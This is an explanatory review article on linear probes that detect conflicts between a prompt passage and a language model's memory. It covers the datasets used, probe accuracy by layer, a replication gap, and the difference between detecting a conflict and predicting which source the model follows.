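# Linear detection of conflicts between context and memory in language models, and what it means for truth probes

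## Context, memory and linear probes

A large language model can answer a factual question from two kinds of information. *Parametric knowledge*, or memory, is the information stored in the model's weights during training. *Contextual knowledge* is the information in a passage in the prompt, whether a user pasted it or a search tool retrieved it. The two often agree, but sometimes the passage supports a different answer from the one the model gives from memory. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) calls this a context-memory knowledge conflict.

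Systems that retrieve documents before answering easily run into conflicts between context and memory. The model's weights are fixed after training, while the documents may be newer, wrong, or deliberately misleading. The surveys cited in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) distinguish these context-memory conflicts from inter-context conflicts, where passages in the prompt contradict each other, and intra-memory conflicts, where the model answers the same question inconsistently.

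When a prompt contains only the question "What is the capital of France?", a model answers Paris from memory. A short passage placed before the question can agree with that memory by saying that Paris is the capital, or conflict with it by saying that Lyon is.

In a preliminary study by the same group, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) found that a linear probe, a very simple classifier, could often tell Lyon-type prompts from Paris-type prompts using only the model's internal activations, before the model began its answer. Conflict with memory is the obvious explanation, but the Lyon passage is also false and an unlikely piece of text, so the probe may be detecting one of those properties instead. Most of the evidence on this comes from open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 1 to 70 billion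 parameters, since a probe needs access to the activations.

### What counts as memory

Researchers find out what a model has in memory by asking it the question alone and recording its reply, called the *closed-book answer*. Zhao and colleagues did this with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and included three worked examples in the prompt to set the answer's format.

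Memory in this sense is whatever the model says, which is often wrong on obscure subjects. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested eight models closed-book on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about Wikidata entities. Llama 2 7B answered 24.1% correctly, Llama 2 70B 43.0%, and GPT-4, the best of the eight, 50.8%. Newer models presumably do better but still give some wrong answers. Xie and colleagues kept the wrong answers in their data because, they argued, the weights store wrong answers just as they store right ones. For example, the answer from memory to a question about who produced the film *The Cardinal* was Martin Ransohoff, but the correct answer is Otto Preminger. A true passage that names Preminger as the producer therefore conflicts with memory.

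The same thing would happen with the capital of France if a weak model answered Lyon:

| Closed-book answer | Passage supports | Conflict with memory? | Passage true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | no | yes |
| Paris | Lyon | yes | no |
| Lyon | Paris | yes | yes |
| Lyon | Lyon | no | no |

A model that answered Marseille from memory would be in conflict with both passages.

A closed-book answer also doesn't show how confident the model is in it. Greedy decoding returns Paris whether the model gives it a probability of 0.99 or 0.35, as long as every alternative is less likely. To try to filter out weak answers, Xie and colleagues had each model write a supporting passage along with its closed-book answer, then showed the model its own passage and asked again. On PopQA, the answer changed in 2.3% of cases for Llama 2 70B and 16.6% for Vicuna 33B, and they dropped those questions. Many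 studies have no such filter, so some of their "conflicts" may be between a passage and little more than a guess.

### The residual stream and the last position

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Each block adds its output to the vector already there. Leaving out the normalisation steps, layer l does the following at a given position:

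h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a is the output of the attention block and m is the output of the feed-forward block. The running total h is called the *residual stream*.

Conflict probes usually take their input from the last position of the prompt. The model computes the first token of its answer from the final layer's vector at that position, so the information that decides between Paris and Lyon must have reached that vector. Suppose both prompts end with "Answer:". The colon's starting vector is the same in both because it depends only on the token, so a probe on that vector could do no better than chance. Any difference in later layers must come through attention from the passage, the only part of the prompts that differs.

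### Linear probes

A linear probe takes the vector h from one layer and computes

P(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

For a conflict probe, y = 1 means the prompt contains a conflicting passage. The probe has one weight in w for each number in h. The term w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression. Geometrically, w is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a prompt's vector lies. Researchers fit w and b without changing the language model.

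Zhao and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer for the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output (their version of the formula has no b). The training loss was the negative log-probability of the correct label plus a penalty of 0.0003 times the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes weights towards zero if they contribute little to the prediction. They ran each task with 20 random seeds and kept the test questions out of the training data. This separation matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a lot about individual questions.

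If the probe does well on new questions, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the label. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction defined by those weights when it answers. The probe may also be detecting something other than what the label names, because the weights will fit any property that correlates with the label in the training data.

### AUROC

Papers in this area often report a probe's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen conflict prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen agreeing prompt.

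Suppose three conflict prompts get raw scores (w·h + b) of 2.0, 0.8 and −0.4, and three agreeing prompts get 0.3, −0.9 and −1.5. The conflict prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one conflict and one agreeing prompt, all except −0.4 against 0.3, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Accuracy with the cut-off at zero is lower, four out of six, because −0.4 and 0.3 both fall on the wrong side.

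Subtracting 3 from every score makes all six negative, so the probe labels every prompt as agreeing and accuracy drops to one half. A shift like this might happen when someone applies an old probe to prompts in a new format. AUROC is still 0.89, since the order has not changed. Reversing the sign of every score would lower AUROC to 1/9, or 0.11. Random scores give 0.5 on average, so a value far below 0.5 means that the scores carry information about the label but rank the two classes backwards.

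### How researchers build conflict data

Zhao and colleagues asked a model each question closed-book, recorded its answer, then put a passage before the question that supported either that answer or a different one. This produced two groups of prompts from the same questions, one with agreeing passages and one with conflicting passages, and the probe had to predict which group an activation came from. Since a question can appear in both groups, its wording alone doesn't reveal the label. The passage might, depending on where it comes from. They used three datasets.

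NQ-Swap, the oldest, is based on the entity substitution method that Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) described in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They started from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. Using name-recognition software, they kept only the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. A program then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity and left the other words unchanged. For example, one passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. The edited version replaces the United States with Taiwan, so Taiwan becomes the answer that the context supports.

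In what Longpre and colleagues call corpus substitution, the substitute is the answer to another question in the dataset and has the same type as the original answer. In a passage about Saint Peter guarding the gates of heaven, this method replaced him with the fashion designer Mary Quant. A "type swap" replaced him with the United Nations. Alias substitution replaced him with Simon Peter, which creates no conflict because he is the same man. Human graders looked at 80 to 100 examples of each sort and judged 84% of the corpus substitutions to be grammatical replacements, compared with 98% for the original passages and 16% for the type swaps.

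Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on question answering and then looked only at questions that a model got right when given the original passage. They did not give the models a closed-book test, in which a model answers without a passage. An edited passage contradicts the reference answer, but whether it conflicts with a particular model's memory depends on what that model would have answered closed-book. If that answer is Austria, then both Germany and Taiwan contradict it, so even the passage meant to agree with the model's memory conflicts with it. The recipe includes a closed-book step for this reason.

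Swapping a name can also make it inconsistent with the surrounding text. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, built Macnoise to avoid this by having GPT-3.5 (for the training data) and GPT-4 (for the evaluation data) rewrite the passage. The prompt asks the model to act as a novelist and gives it the question, the document and the accepted answers. The new document must still answer the question, be about as long as the old one, and either leave out the original answer or stop supporting it. In their example about the founder of Victoria's Secret, the Wikipedia passage names Roy Raymond and his wife Gaye Raymond. Entity substitution changes his name to Patrick Denham but leaves his wife as Gaye Raymond. The GPT-4 version names John Thompson and his wife Gaye Thompson, and uses the new name through the rest of the story.

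Hong and colleagues checked 146 of the rewritten documents by hand. The GPT model had kept most of the text and made small edits around the new answer in 45.2% of them, only swapped the name for one that fits in 24.0%, rewritten the text largely from scratch in 21.9%, and added sentences to support the new answer in 8.9%. They built the set to test systems that read several retrieved documents at once, some of them false, which they call "counterfactual noise". This tests inter-context conflict. The probing work tests context-memory conflict instead, by showing a language model a single rewritten passage and comparing it with the model's closed-book answer. In these experiments, the passage that agrees with the model's answer is ordinary Wikipedia text, while the conflicting passage is GPT output.

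ConflictQA, from Xie and colleagues, starts from the model's memory instead of a document. The model answers a question closed-book and writes a paragraph of background supporting its answer. The experimenters then choose a counter-answer, and ChatGPT writes a passage supporting that. For PopQA questions that the model answered correctly, the counter-answer is a false one of the same type. If the model was wrong, they use the true answer from PopQA, which is why Otto Preminger was the conflicting answer. For yes-or-no questions from a second dataset, StrategyQA, they flip the model's answer.

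A separate language model then removes pairs in which the passage does not support the answer. In a manual check of 200 examples, this filter was right 99% of the time. Of the original 14,267 PopQA questions, 8,027 remained after all the steps for Llama 2 7B and 3,787 for Vicuna 33B, so each model has its own version of the dataset.

One item in the Xie set closely resembles the Paris and Lyon prompts. The question is "What is the capital of Kingdom of France?", the answer from memory is Paris, and ChatGPT's passage argues for Néma, a town in Mauritania, citing the French government's official website. The passages in the set read smoothly, with no stray names left over from an edit. But the model under test writes the agreeing passage and ChatGPT writes the conflicting one, so for every model except ChatGPT the two passages differ in author as well as in answer. (*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts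 for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses the name *ConflictQA*, for a different benchmark built from questions with evidence in text documents and knowledge graphs.)

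## Detecting a conflict before the model answers

In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues reported that their conflict probes reached 90% accuracy on Llama 3 8B before the model began its answer. Both groups of prompts came from the same questions, so guessing would give about 50%. Later work builds on this result.

The probe was meant to detect conflicts with less computation than existing methods. One earlier method had the model write down what it knew, then compare that with the passage sentence by sentence, which takes several rounds of text generation. A probe only needs activations that the model computes anyway.

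### The signal by layer

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. Each layer has separate probes for the residual stream (which Zhao and colleagues call the hidden state), the attention output and the MLP output, making 96 probes in total. All read from the last position of the prompt.

On NQ-Swap, the dataset of passages with swapped names, accuracy is at chance in the early layers, starts to rise at around layer 8, peaks at layers 13 to 14, and then falls slightly until the last layer. The paper's introduction gives the 90% figure and links it to the signal in these middle layers.

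AUROC also peaks at layer 14, but it rises from the first layer, while accuracy is still at chance. The cut-off may be in the wrong place, because the probe's formula has no constant term and so the probe can't shift it to fit the data.

Zhao and colleagues' linear probe finds little information about the conflict at the last position in the early layers. They concluded that the residual stream contains none in those layers, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports. The vectors at the positions of "Lyon" and "Paris" in the passage differ from the start, before attention has carried anything to the last position.

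The penalty on the probe's weights may also explain some of the rise in accuracy between layers 8 and 14. A probe needs larger weights to get the same score from smaller activations, but the penalty pushes weights toward zero. Activations are typically smaller in early layers than in later ones, and Zhao and colleagues don't mention rescaling them. The penalty probably doesn't explain most of the rise, though, because activations keep growing after layer 14 and accuracy does not.

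After layer 14, the probes on the attention and MLP outputs do much worse than the probes on the residual stream. A block's output holds only what that block adds, while the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added unless later layers cancel it or obscure it with larger additions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later blocks add no further information about the conflict. This is consistent with the middle layers adding the signal to the residual stream, where most of it remains through the final layer.

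### Other models and datasets

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B on all three datasets. The signal again peaked around layers 13 to 14 and then gradually declined, whether the conflicting passage was a Wikipedia text with a swapped name (NQ-Swap), a GPT rewrite (Macnoise) or a text that ChatGPT wrote to support a chosen answer (ConflictQA).

This is useful because the datasets have different flaws. Names that clash with the surrounding text could help a probe on NQ-Swap but not on ConflictQA, where the probe could instead use the difference in authorship between the two passages. Three curves of the same shape show that whatever the probes found becomes decodable at about the same depth, but the probes may have found different properties.

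In the companion paper on steering, Zhao and colleagues added Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They again used NQ-Swap and the same training procedure, and measured AUROC on held-out data. For both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 7B, AUROC rises from the first layer to the middle layers and then drops, with the largest drop in the MLP and attention outputs.

A fourth model comes from Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, who trained a conflict probe on the final prompt token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model from Alibaba. Yen used 852 activations from NQ-Swap and a compressed, 4-bit version of the model. Averaged over 20 ways of splitting the questions into training and test sets, accuracy was 88% at layer 20 and 82% at layer 28, the last. At layer 8 it was 56%, close to chance. So the general shape holds in this model too, but a probe at layer 20 of 28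 reads from about 70% of the way through the network, against just over 40% for layers 13 and 14 of Llama 3 8B. Anyone who wants to use a conflict probe on a new model has to search for the layer again. (Yen built the probe to apply it to a different task, where random directions sometimes scored as high as it did.)

### A replication that reached 80%

Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025) reproduced the experiment in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*. At layer 13 of Llama 3 8B, their conflict probe reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 90% in the original paper. They then tested whether conflict probes also detect hallucinated answers, and in their tests the probes mostly didn't.

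Both groups used NQ-Swap and the same model, so neither the dataset nor the model can explain the gap. Chance in the choice of test questions is also unlikely to explain it, since even with only 1,000 test prompts, the standard error on an accuracy of 80% would be about 1.3 points.

Part of the gap may come from the figure used for comparison. Laraspata and colleagues give the original result as about 85%, and all these values are rounded. If 85% is closer to the plotted curve and the 90% in an introduction was rounded up generously, only about five points are left to explain.

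The set-ups also differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Laraspata and colleagues | Yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| NQ-Swap data | size not stated | all 4,746 pairs | 852 activations |
| Closed-book test of memory | yes | none described for their own data | none described for the training data |
| Both prompts of a pair kept on the same side of the split | yes | no split described | yes |
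| Weight of the L1 penalty | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | not stated |
| Accuracy | 90% | about 80%, layer 13 | 88%, layer 20 |

The closed-book test probably matters most. Laraspata and colleagues labelled every original passage "non-conflict" and every edited passage "conflict", but the "non-conflict" label is wrong whenever Llama 3 8B's answer from memory would have differed from the passage's.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each paired once with its original passage and once with an edited one, for 2,000 prompts. Suppose also that the model gives the original answer from memory to 600 of the questions. Then 400 of the original passages conflict with memory, and so do nearly all of the edited ones, since the model would hardly ever guess the substitute answer. A perfect detector of conflict with memory would flag about 1,400 prompts. Because only the edited passages are labeled as conflicts,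 400 of those flags would count as mistakes, and the detector's measured accuracy would be about 80%.

That matches the number in the replication, but the match would be a coincidence. If the model knew only 400 of the 1,000 answers, the same perfect detector would score 70%, and a probe that reached 80% would have to use something besides conflict with memory, such as traces of the edit. Laraspata and colleagues don't report how many of the questions Llama 3 8B answers correctly closed-book. Knowing that number would make it much clearer what the probe detects.

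Another candidate is how the data were split. Each question in NQ-Swap has two nearly identical prompts. A random split may put the Paris prompt in the training set and the Lyon prompt in the test set. A probe that has memorised prompts about the capital of France as "agreeing" then wrongly gives the Lyon prompt the same label.

Yen ran into this problem at layer 8 of the Qwen model, where a random split of the prompts gave an accuracy of 24%, far below chance. Keeping the two prompts of each pair together raised this to 56%. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by not using the same question in both the training and test sets. Laraspata and colleagues describe an 80/20 split for their hallucination probes but none for their conflict probes, so they may have used a random split, which could have lowered their accuracy. The effect could be much smaller at layer 13 of Llama 3 8B than at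 layer 8 of Qwen, because memorised questions mislead a probe less when the real signal is strong. If they had no separate test set, their reported accuracy would be too high and the true gap would be larger.

The third difference is the L1 penalty, which Laraspata and colleagues give as 0.0002 × 3, twice the original value. A stronger penalty can lower accuracy somewhat, but doubling a small one seems unlikely to lower it by ten points.

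Nobody has changed these settings one at a time, so the cause of the gap is still unknown. For now, it seems fair to say that a linear probe detects the NQ-Swap labels with 80 to 90% accuracy in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) reports detecting conflicts with up to 80.65% accuracy, but this is not another replication, because its probe predicts whether the answer relies on memory or on the prompt.

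### Reading conflicts token by token

The experiments so far used one vector per prompt. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (February 2026) trained probes that make a prediction at every token while a model writes a long chain of reasoning. They used three models that take both images and text: R1-Onevision (7 billion parameters), Ocean-R1 (7 billion) and Llama-3.2V-11B-cot (11 billion).

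An image adds another source of information, so there are three pairs of sources that can disagree. Tang and colleagues built a set of prompts for each pair:

- **Vision against text.** They took about 1,000 photographs and had commercial language models write a misleading description of each.
- **Vision against prior knowledge.** These prompts use AI-generated images that defy common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand.
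- **Prior knowledge against text.** These prompts take a question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions, and list several wrong answers as possible reasons. This is the closest of the three to context-memory conflict.

They call a contradiction of this kind in the input an *objective conflict*. It doesn't necessarily affect the model's reasoning at a given step. For example, a model could describe the sand for three sentences before writing that the boat is at sea. So they also define an *effective conflict*, which is present at any step where the model relies on incompatible information. Depending on the model, 78% to 90% of the answers contained at least one effective conflict.

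To find the effective conflicts, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5 break each answer into short factual claims and label each claim as supported or as one of the three types of conflict. This gave about 155,000 labelled claims from 7,522 answers. Three human annotators checked around a tenth of them and agreed well on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Every token in a claim then got the claim's label.

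GPT-5 assigned these labels from the prompt, the correct answer and the model's output, without access to the activations. Its instructions define a vision-prior conflict as a claim that contradicts the image because of the model's prior expectations, and a prior-text conflict as a claim that accepts a false assumption from the prompt. Both labels therefore apply only to errors. If a model reads a list of false reasons and correctly rejects them, its claims are labelled as supported, even though the prompt contradicts the model's stored knowledge. The probe may therefore be learning to detect that the model is making a false claim, or one taken from the prompt, rather than the conflict itself.

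There was also no closed-book test. For prior-text conflicts, the correct answers from TruthfulQA stand in for the model's memory. But models often repeat misconceptions on TruthfulQA questions, so the false text in some prompts probably agrees with what the model would have answered without it. In the terms used for the Paris and Lyon prompts, these cases have a false passage but no conflict.

### Linear probes against MLP probes

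The probe has four outputs, one for each type of conflict and one for no conflict. In the linear version, a matrix turns the residual stream at one token into four scores, and softmax turns these into probabilities. For comparison, Tang and colleagues also trained a small neural network (an MLP, separate from the MLP blocks inside the language model) with three hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units. If the network did much better, the information would be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

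Conflict tokens make up only about 4% to 7% of all tokens, so errors on them counted about ten times as much in training. The probes read layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller models and layer 39 of 40 in the larger one, after a scan of all layers showed a strong signal there.

Tang and colleagues conclude that a linear probe performs about as well as the network and that the conflicts are linearly separable. Their results support this for telling the types of conflict apart. When they took the highest-scoring token in each labelled claim, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96 for vision-prior conflicts, 0.98 to 0.99 for prior-text conflicts and 0.97 to 0.99 for vision-text conflicts. The network was no better on average, and it was three to five points worse on prior-text conflicts. That gap must come from how the network was trained, since a network of this kind can also represent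 a linear rule.

For the question of whether there is any conflict at all, the picture is different. These are the AUROC values for separating the no-conflict class from the rest:

| Model | Every token, linear | Every token, MLP | Highest token per claim, linear | Highest token per claim, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision 7B | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Ocean-R1 7B | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
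| Llama-3.2V 11B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The network beats the linear probe by 7 to 14 points over all tokens. The gap shrinks to 3 or 4 points when only the highest-scoring token in each claim is used. But that method requires knowing where each claim begins and ends, which GPT-5 identified only after the answer was complete. A detector that runs while the model is writing has to use something closer to the first two columns.

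Tang and colleagues also report that when the probe has to make a decision at each token, it correctly passes 88.7% of the tokens without a conflict but misses 46.6% of the conflict tokens, including two thirds of those in vision-prior conflicts. At these rates, in an answer of 1,000 tokens with 50 conflict tokens, the probe would flag about 27 of the 50 and about 107 of the other 950, so only one flag in five would be correct. Some of the missed tokens are probably words like "the" inside a labelled claim, so it makes sense to combine scores over several tokens before raising an alarm.

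Once the probe has flagged a conflict token, it classifies the type correctly 99.4% of the time for prior-text conflicts and 94.8% for vision-text conflicts. Tang and colleagues could also identify every prior-text prompt for two of the models by counting the flags over a whole answer. These results are less impressive because each type of conflict has its own source dataset and style of prompt. All the prior-text prompts contain a list of wrong reasons followed by the same instruction, and the vision-prior prompts all ask for four fixed steps of reasoning, so a probe could score 100% by detecting the template. Distinguishing conflict from no conflict is less affected by this problem, because both kinds of token occur within the same answers, but the linear probe is weakest at that task.

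The study extends conflict probing to longer outputs and to images, but it adds little to the evidence that a linear probe can detect context-memory conflict as such. It also doesn't test detection before the answer, because the vectors come from a model that has already written part of its answer.

### What "before generation" means

A language model processes all the tokens in the prompt in a single forward pass before it produces the first token of the answer. To produce the second token, it runs again with the first one added to the input.

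The conflict probe of Zhao and colleagues takes its vector from that first pass. With the Lyon prompt, the sequence is as follows:

1. The model receives the passage about Lyon, the question, and "Answer:".
2. Layers 1 to 14 update the vector at the colon, and attention brings in information from the passage and the question.
3. The probe computes its conflict score from that vector.
4. Layers 15 to 32 finish the pass, and the model picks its first token, perhaps "Lyon".

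The score is therefore available before the model generates any answer token, and in principle even before the pass finishes. Computing it adds almost no computation to the pass, which takes billions of multiplications per token in an 8-billion-parameter model. The closed-book answers are needed only to label the training data, so once the probe is trained, a system can check a new prompt without asking the model the question a second time.

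This makes the method attractive for systems that retrieve documents. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes one such system, which runs each retrieved statement through the model and applies a conflict probe to the hidden state. Before the model writes its answer, the system puts markers around the statements that the probe classifies as conflicting. The probe was trained on MQuAKE, a dataset for editing facts in language models, with statements from before an edit as the agreeing class and statements from after it as the conflicting class.

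"Before generation" means after the model has processed the passage but before it generates an answer. The Lyon passage is part of the input, and by layer 14 it has already influenced the vector that the probe reads. The method therefore can't detect that a document will cause a conflict before the document enters the model. It can't keep a malicious document away from the model, but it can still stop the answer from reaching the user.

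The model may already have begun to settle on an answer when the probe detects the conflict. The layers leading up to the first token work out what that token will be, and the probe reads from the middle of them, where the vector may already lean towards Lyon or Paris. Zhao and colleagues found that a separate probe, for which of the two sources the model will follow, reaches its peak only two or three layers later.

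High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the signal, which is true of any probe. Suppose that every Lyon passage in the data were slightly longer than its Paris twin. If the vector at the last position varied with the length of the prompt, a probe could use that to separate the two groups perfectly, but this wouldn't show that the model uses length to choose between Lyon and Paris. To show that the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the answer changes, as they do in steering experiments.

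Zhao and colleagues sometimes go further, writing that they probe the last position to determine whether the model is "aware" of the conflict and concluding that language models have internal mechanisms for identifying conflicts. But the labels come from comparing passage and memory outside the model, and the model has no access to the probe's weights. The model may contain a component that computes a similar score and passes it to later layers, but the probe would be just as accurate without that component.

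A probe may detect a conflict that the model can't report. One could test this fairly easily by giving the model the same prompts, asking whether the passage contradicts what it would have answered on its own, and comparing its replies with the probe's scores. If the probe were right 90% of the time and the replies were close to chance, the activations would contain the information, but not as a judgment that the model could act on or tell the user about. Zhao and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so their result doesn't show whether the model can report the conflicts that the probe detects.

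## Conflict versus the choice between context and memory

Papers on knowledge conflicts often use the same name for two different labels. One label records whether the passage disagrees with the model's memory. The other records whether the model answers from the passage or from memory. If a model answers Paris closed-book, a passage that gives Lyon as the answer conflicts with its memory, whichever city the model then names. The second label is "passage" if the model names Lyon and "memory" if it names Paris.

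For a model that answers Paris from memory, the labels combine as follows:

| Passage | Model's answer | Conflict with memory? | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| says Paris | Paris | no | unclear, since both supply Paris |
| says Lyon | Lyon | yes | context |
| says Lyon | Paris | yes | memory |
| says Lyon | Marseille | yes | neither |
| is about medieval poetry | Paris | no | memory |

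The poetry passage is an example from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which cites a 2024 study of six models by Cheng and colleagues. In over 60% of cases, putting a passage before the question changed the models' closed-book answer, even if the passage was irrelevant. A model can therefore stop giving its memorized answer even when the passage doesn't contradict that answer.

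When a passage contradicts a model's memory, the model sometimes follows the passage and sometimes its memory. In the steering experiments of Zhao and colleagues, before any steering, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer to 42.7% of the conflicting NQ-Swap prompts and its own closed-book answer to 26.6%. The remaining 31% matched neither, although some may be correct answers in different wording, since scoring required an exact match. On Macnoise, which uses GPT-written passages, the same model followed the passage 69.4% of the time. Every prompt in both sets has the same conflict label, but how often the model follows the passage varies a lot with the kind of passage, and perhaps with the questions, which also differ between the sets.

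Neither label indicates which source is right. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) tested a signal that fired whenever adding the passage changed the model's most likely next token. This signal was barely better than chance at identifying the more reliable source. Signals that compared the model's confidence with and without the passage did clearly better.

The two labels are easy to mix up, as with Bae and colleagues' probe, because a probe for either can use the same activations.

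### A probe for the source

Zhao and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict the source of the model's answer. They used only prompts with conflicting passages and split them by answer, putting prompts where the model said Lyon in one group and those where it said Paris in the other. Since every prompt contains a conflict, the probes can't separate the groups just by detecting one.

In Llama 3 8B, the source probe's performance rises gradually from the first layer to layer 16. It peaks at around layer 17 in further runs with Llama 2 7B on NQ-Swap and Macnoise, and with Llama 3 8B on Macnoise. The conflict probe peaks at layers 13 to 14.

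The source probe can only label a prompt as context or memory, so it would mislabel the 31% of prompts where the model's answer, like Marseille, matches neither source. This limits its use for predicting behaviour, because nobody knows before the model answers which prompts those are.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the hidden states themselves look different in the two groups. When the model follows the passage, the vector at the last position is more "skewed", by which they mean that a few of its entries are much larger than the rest. (In statistics, skewness usually means asymmetry.) They used three measures:

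- **Kurtosis** averages the fourth powers of the standardised entries, so a few extreme entries make it large.
- **The Gini index** is the measure of income inequality, here applied to the sizes of the entries.
- **The Hoyer index** compares two norms of the vector. For a vector with d entries it equals (√d − L1/L2)/(√d − 1), where L1 is the sum of the absolute entries and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares.

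For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have an L2 norm of 2, but the Hoyer index is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

In Llama 3 8B on NQ-Swap, the difference between the groups is clear from layer 20 to layer 30. In Llama 2 7B it starts at layer 17, and it also appears on Macnoise and ConflictQA. It doesn't appear in the outputs of the attention or MLP blocks. The groups don't differ significantly in their L1 or L2 norms either, so the difference lies in how the vector's size is spread over its entries.

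Zhao and colleagues do not settle what causes the skew. One possibility is that the model makes a more confident prediction when it copies a name from the prompt than when it recalls one, and that the later layers represent a confident prediction with a few large entries. The skew would then result from the choice of source. The timing fits this explanation, since the skew is clearest several layers after the source probe peaks.

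### Does detection come before the decision?

Zhao and colleagues infer from the order of the two peaks that the model selects which knowledge to use after it detects the conflict. This is a natural reading, but the order of the peaks doesn't establish it.

Suppose the middle layers bring two candidates to the last position, Lyon from the passage with strength 8 and Paris from memory with strength 6, and the later layers output the stronger one. As soon as both candidates are present, a conflict probe can distinguish this prompt from one where both sources supply Paris. A source probe depends on their relative strength, which may settle a few layers later. The conflict probe's accuracy would then peak at an earlier layer, even though no part of the model detects conflicts or uses such a signal to choose between the answers.

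The peaks are also hard to compare. The two probes learn different tasks from different sets of prompts, and the source task may be harder. These differences could partly explain a gap of two or three layers between the peaks of two gradual curves. The source probe also improves from the first layer on, so some information about the source is probably available before the conflict probe peaks. Ordering the two signals by where they first appear, instead of where they peak, could give a different result.

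A better test would be to remove the conflict information from the vector at layers 13 and 14, leave everything else as intact as possible, and see whether the model still chooses the same source. If it did, the choice wouldn't depend on that information.

### Predicting the source from single facts

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, trained source probes on much shorter prompts. They started from ParaRel, a collection of facts written as subject-relation-object triples, such as (Harare, capital of, Zimbabwe). To find out what a model had in memory, they gave it the subject and relation, a description of the kind of answer they wanted, and one example.

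Tighidet and colleagues then added a sentence with a different object before the prompt and had the model complete the prompt again, as in "Harare is the capital city of Florida. Harare is the capital city of". Pythia-1.4B continued with Zimbabwe, its answer from memory. Llama 3 8B, given a sentence that put the headquarters of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Lyon, continued with Lyon, although its answer from memory was Atlanta. They discarded completions that matched neither the added sentence nor the model's answer from memory.

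They used Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each model, they trained linear probes on the attention output and on two stages of the MLP block, at three places in the prompt: the false object (Florida), the subject in the second sentence (Harare), and the relation in the second sentence ("is the capital city of"). If one of these had several tokens, they used its last token.

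ParaRel has 5,313 pairs of subject and relation. Removing those where the subject reveals the object, such as Princeton University Press being located in Princeton, left about 3,600. Each fact was paired with the three false objects the model found least likely, which made about 10,000 prompts. This choice of objects may affect what the probe learns. The models followed the false sentence most of the time, so balancing the two classes reduced the number of prompts to about 2,000.

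To check that the probe wasn't just learning facts about certain topics, they sorted the relations into eight groups, such as geography, religion and media. They trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, with no similar subjects or objects in both, and repeated this for every group. The test is demanding, but the groups differ greatly in size. The largest, on geography and language, has 2,815 examples, and the one on naming has 6.

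Accuracy was highest at the relation position, reaching 87% for Pythia-1.4B at layer 15, compared with 50% for guessing. The MLP activations predicted the source better than the attention outputs. The 87% is the highest of many combinations of model, layer, block and position, so it is probably somewhat inflated. Accuracy also varied with which prompts were left after balancing, in some cases with a standard deviation of up to 11 points, although Tighidet and colleagues report that their conclusions held for every selection.

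The probes predicted the source better than chance even at the false object, before the model had processed the second sentence. The activations there probably contain something that makes one source more likely, such as how familiar the subject is, rather than a choice made before the request for an answer. Tighidet and colleagues found that subjects appeared significantly more often in a large training corpus when the models answered from memory than when they followed the sentence.

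As a control, they trained probes on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false object and can't carry information from it. Accuracy was about 50%, as expected. This control is weaker than it seems, because the first token is often only part of the subject's name and may contain little information about how familiar the subject is. The last token of the subject in the first sentence would be better, because it also comes before the false object but the model has processed the whole name by then. If a probe there predicted the source well, familiarity would explain part of the result.

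### Predicting the source without a conflict

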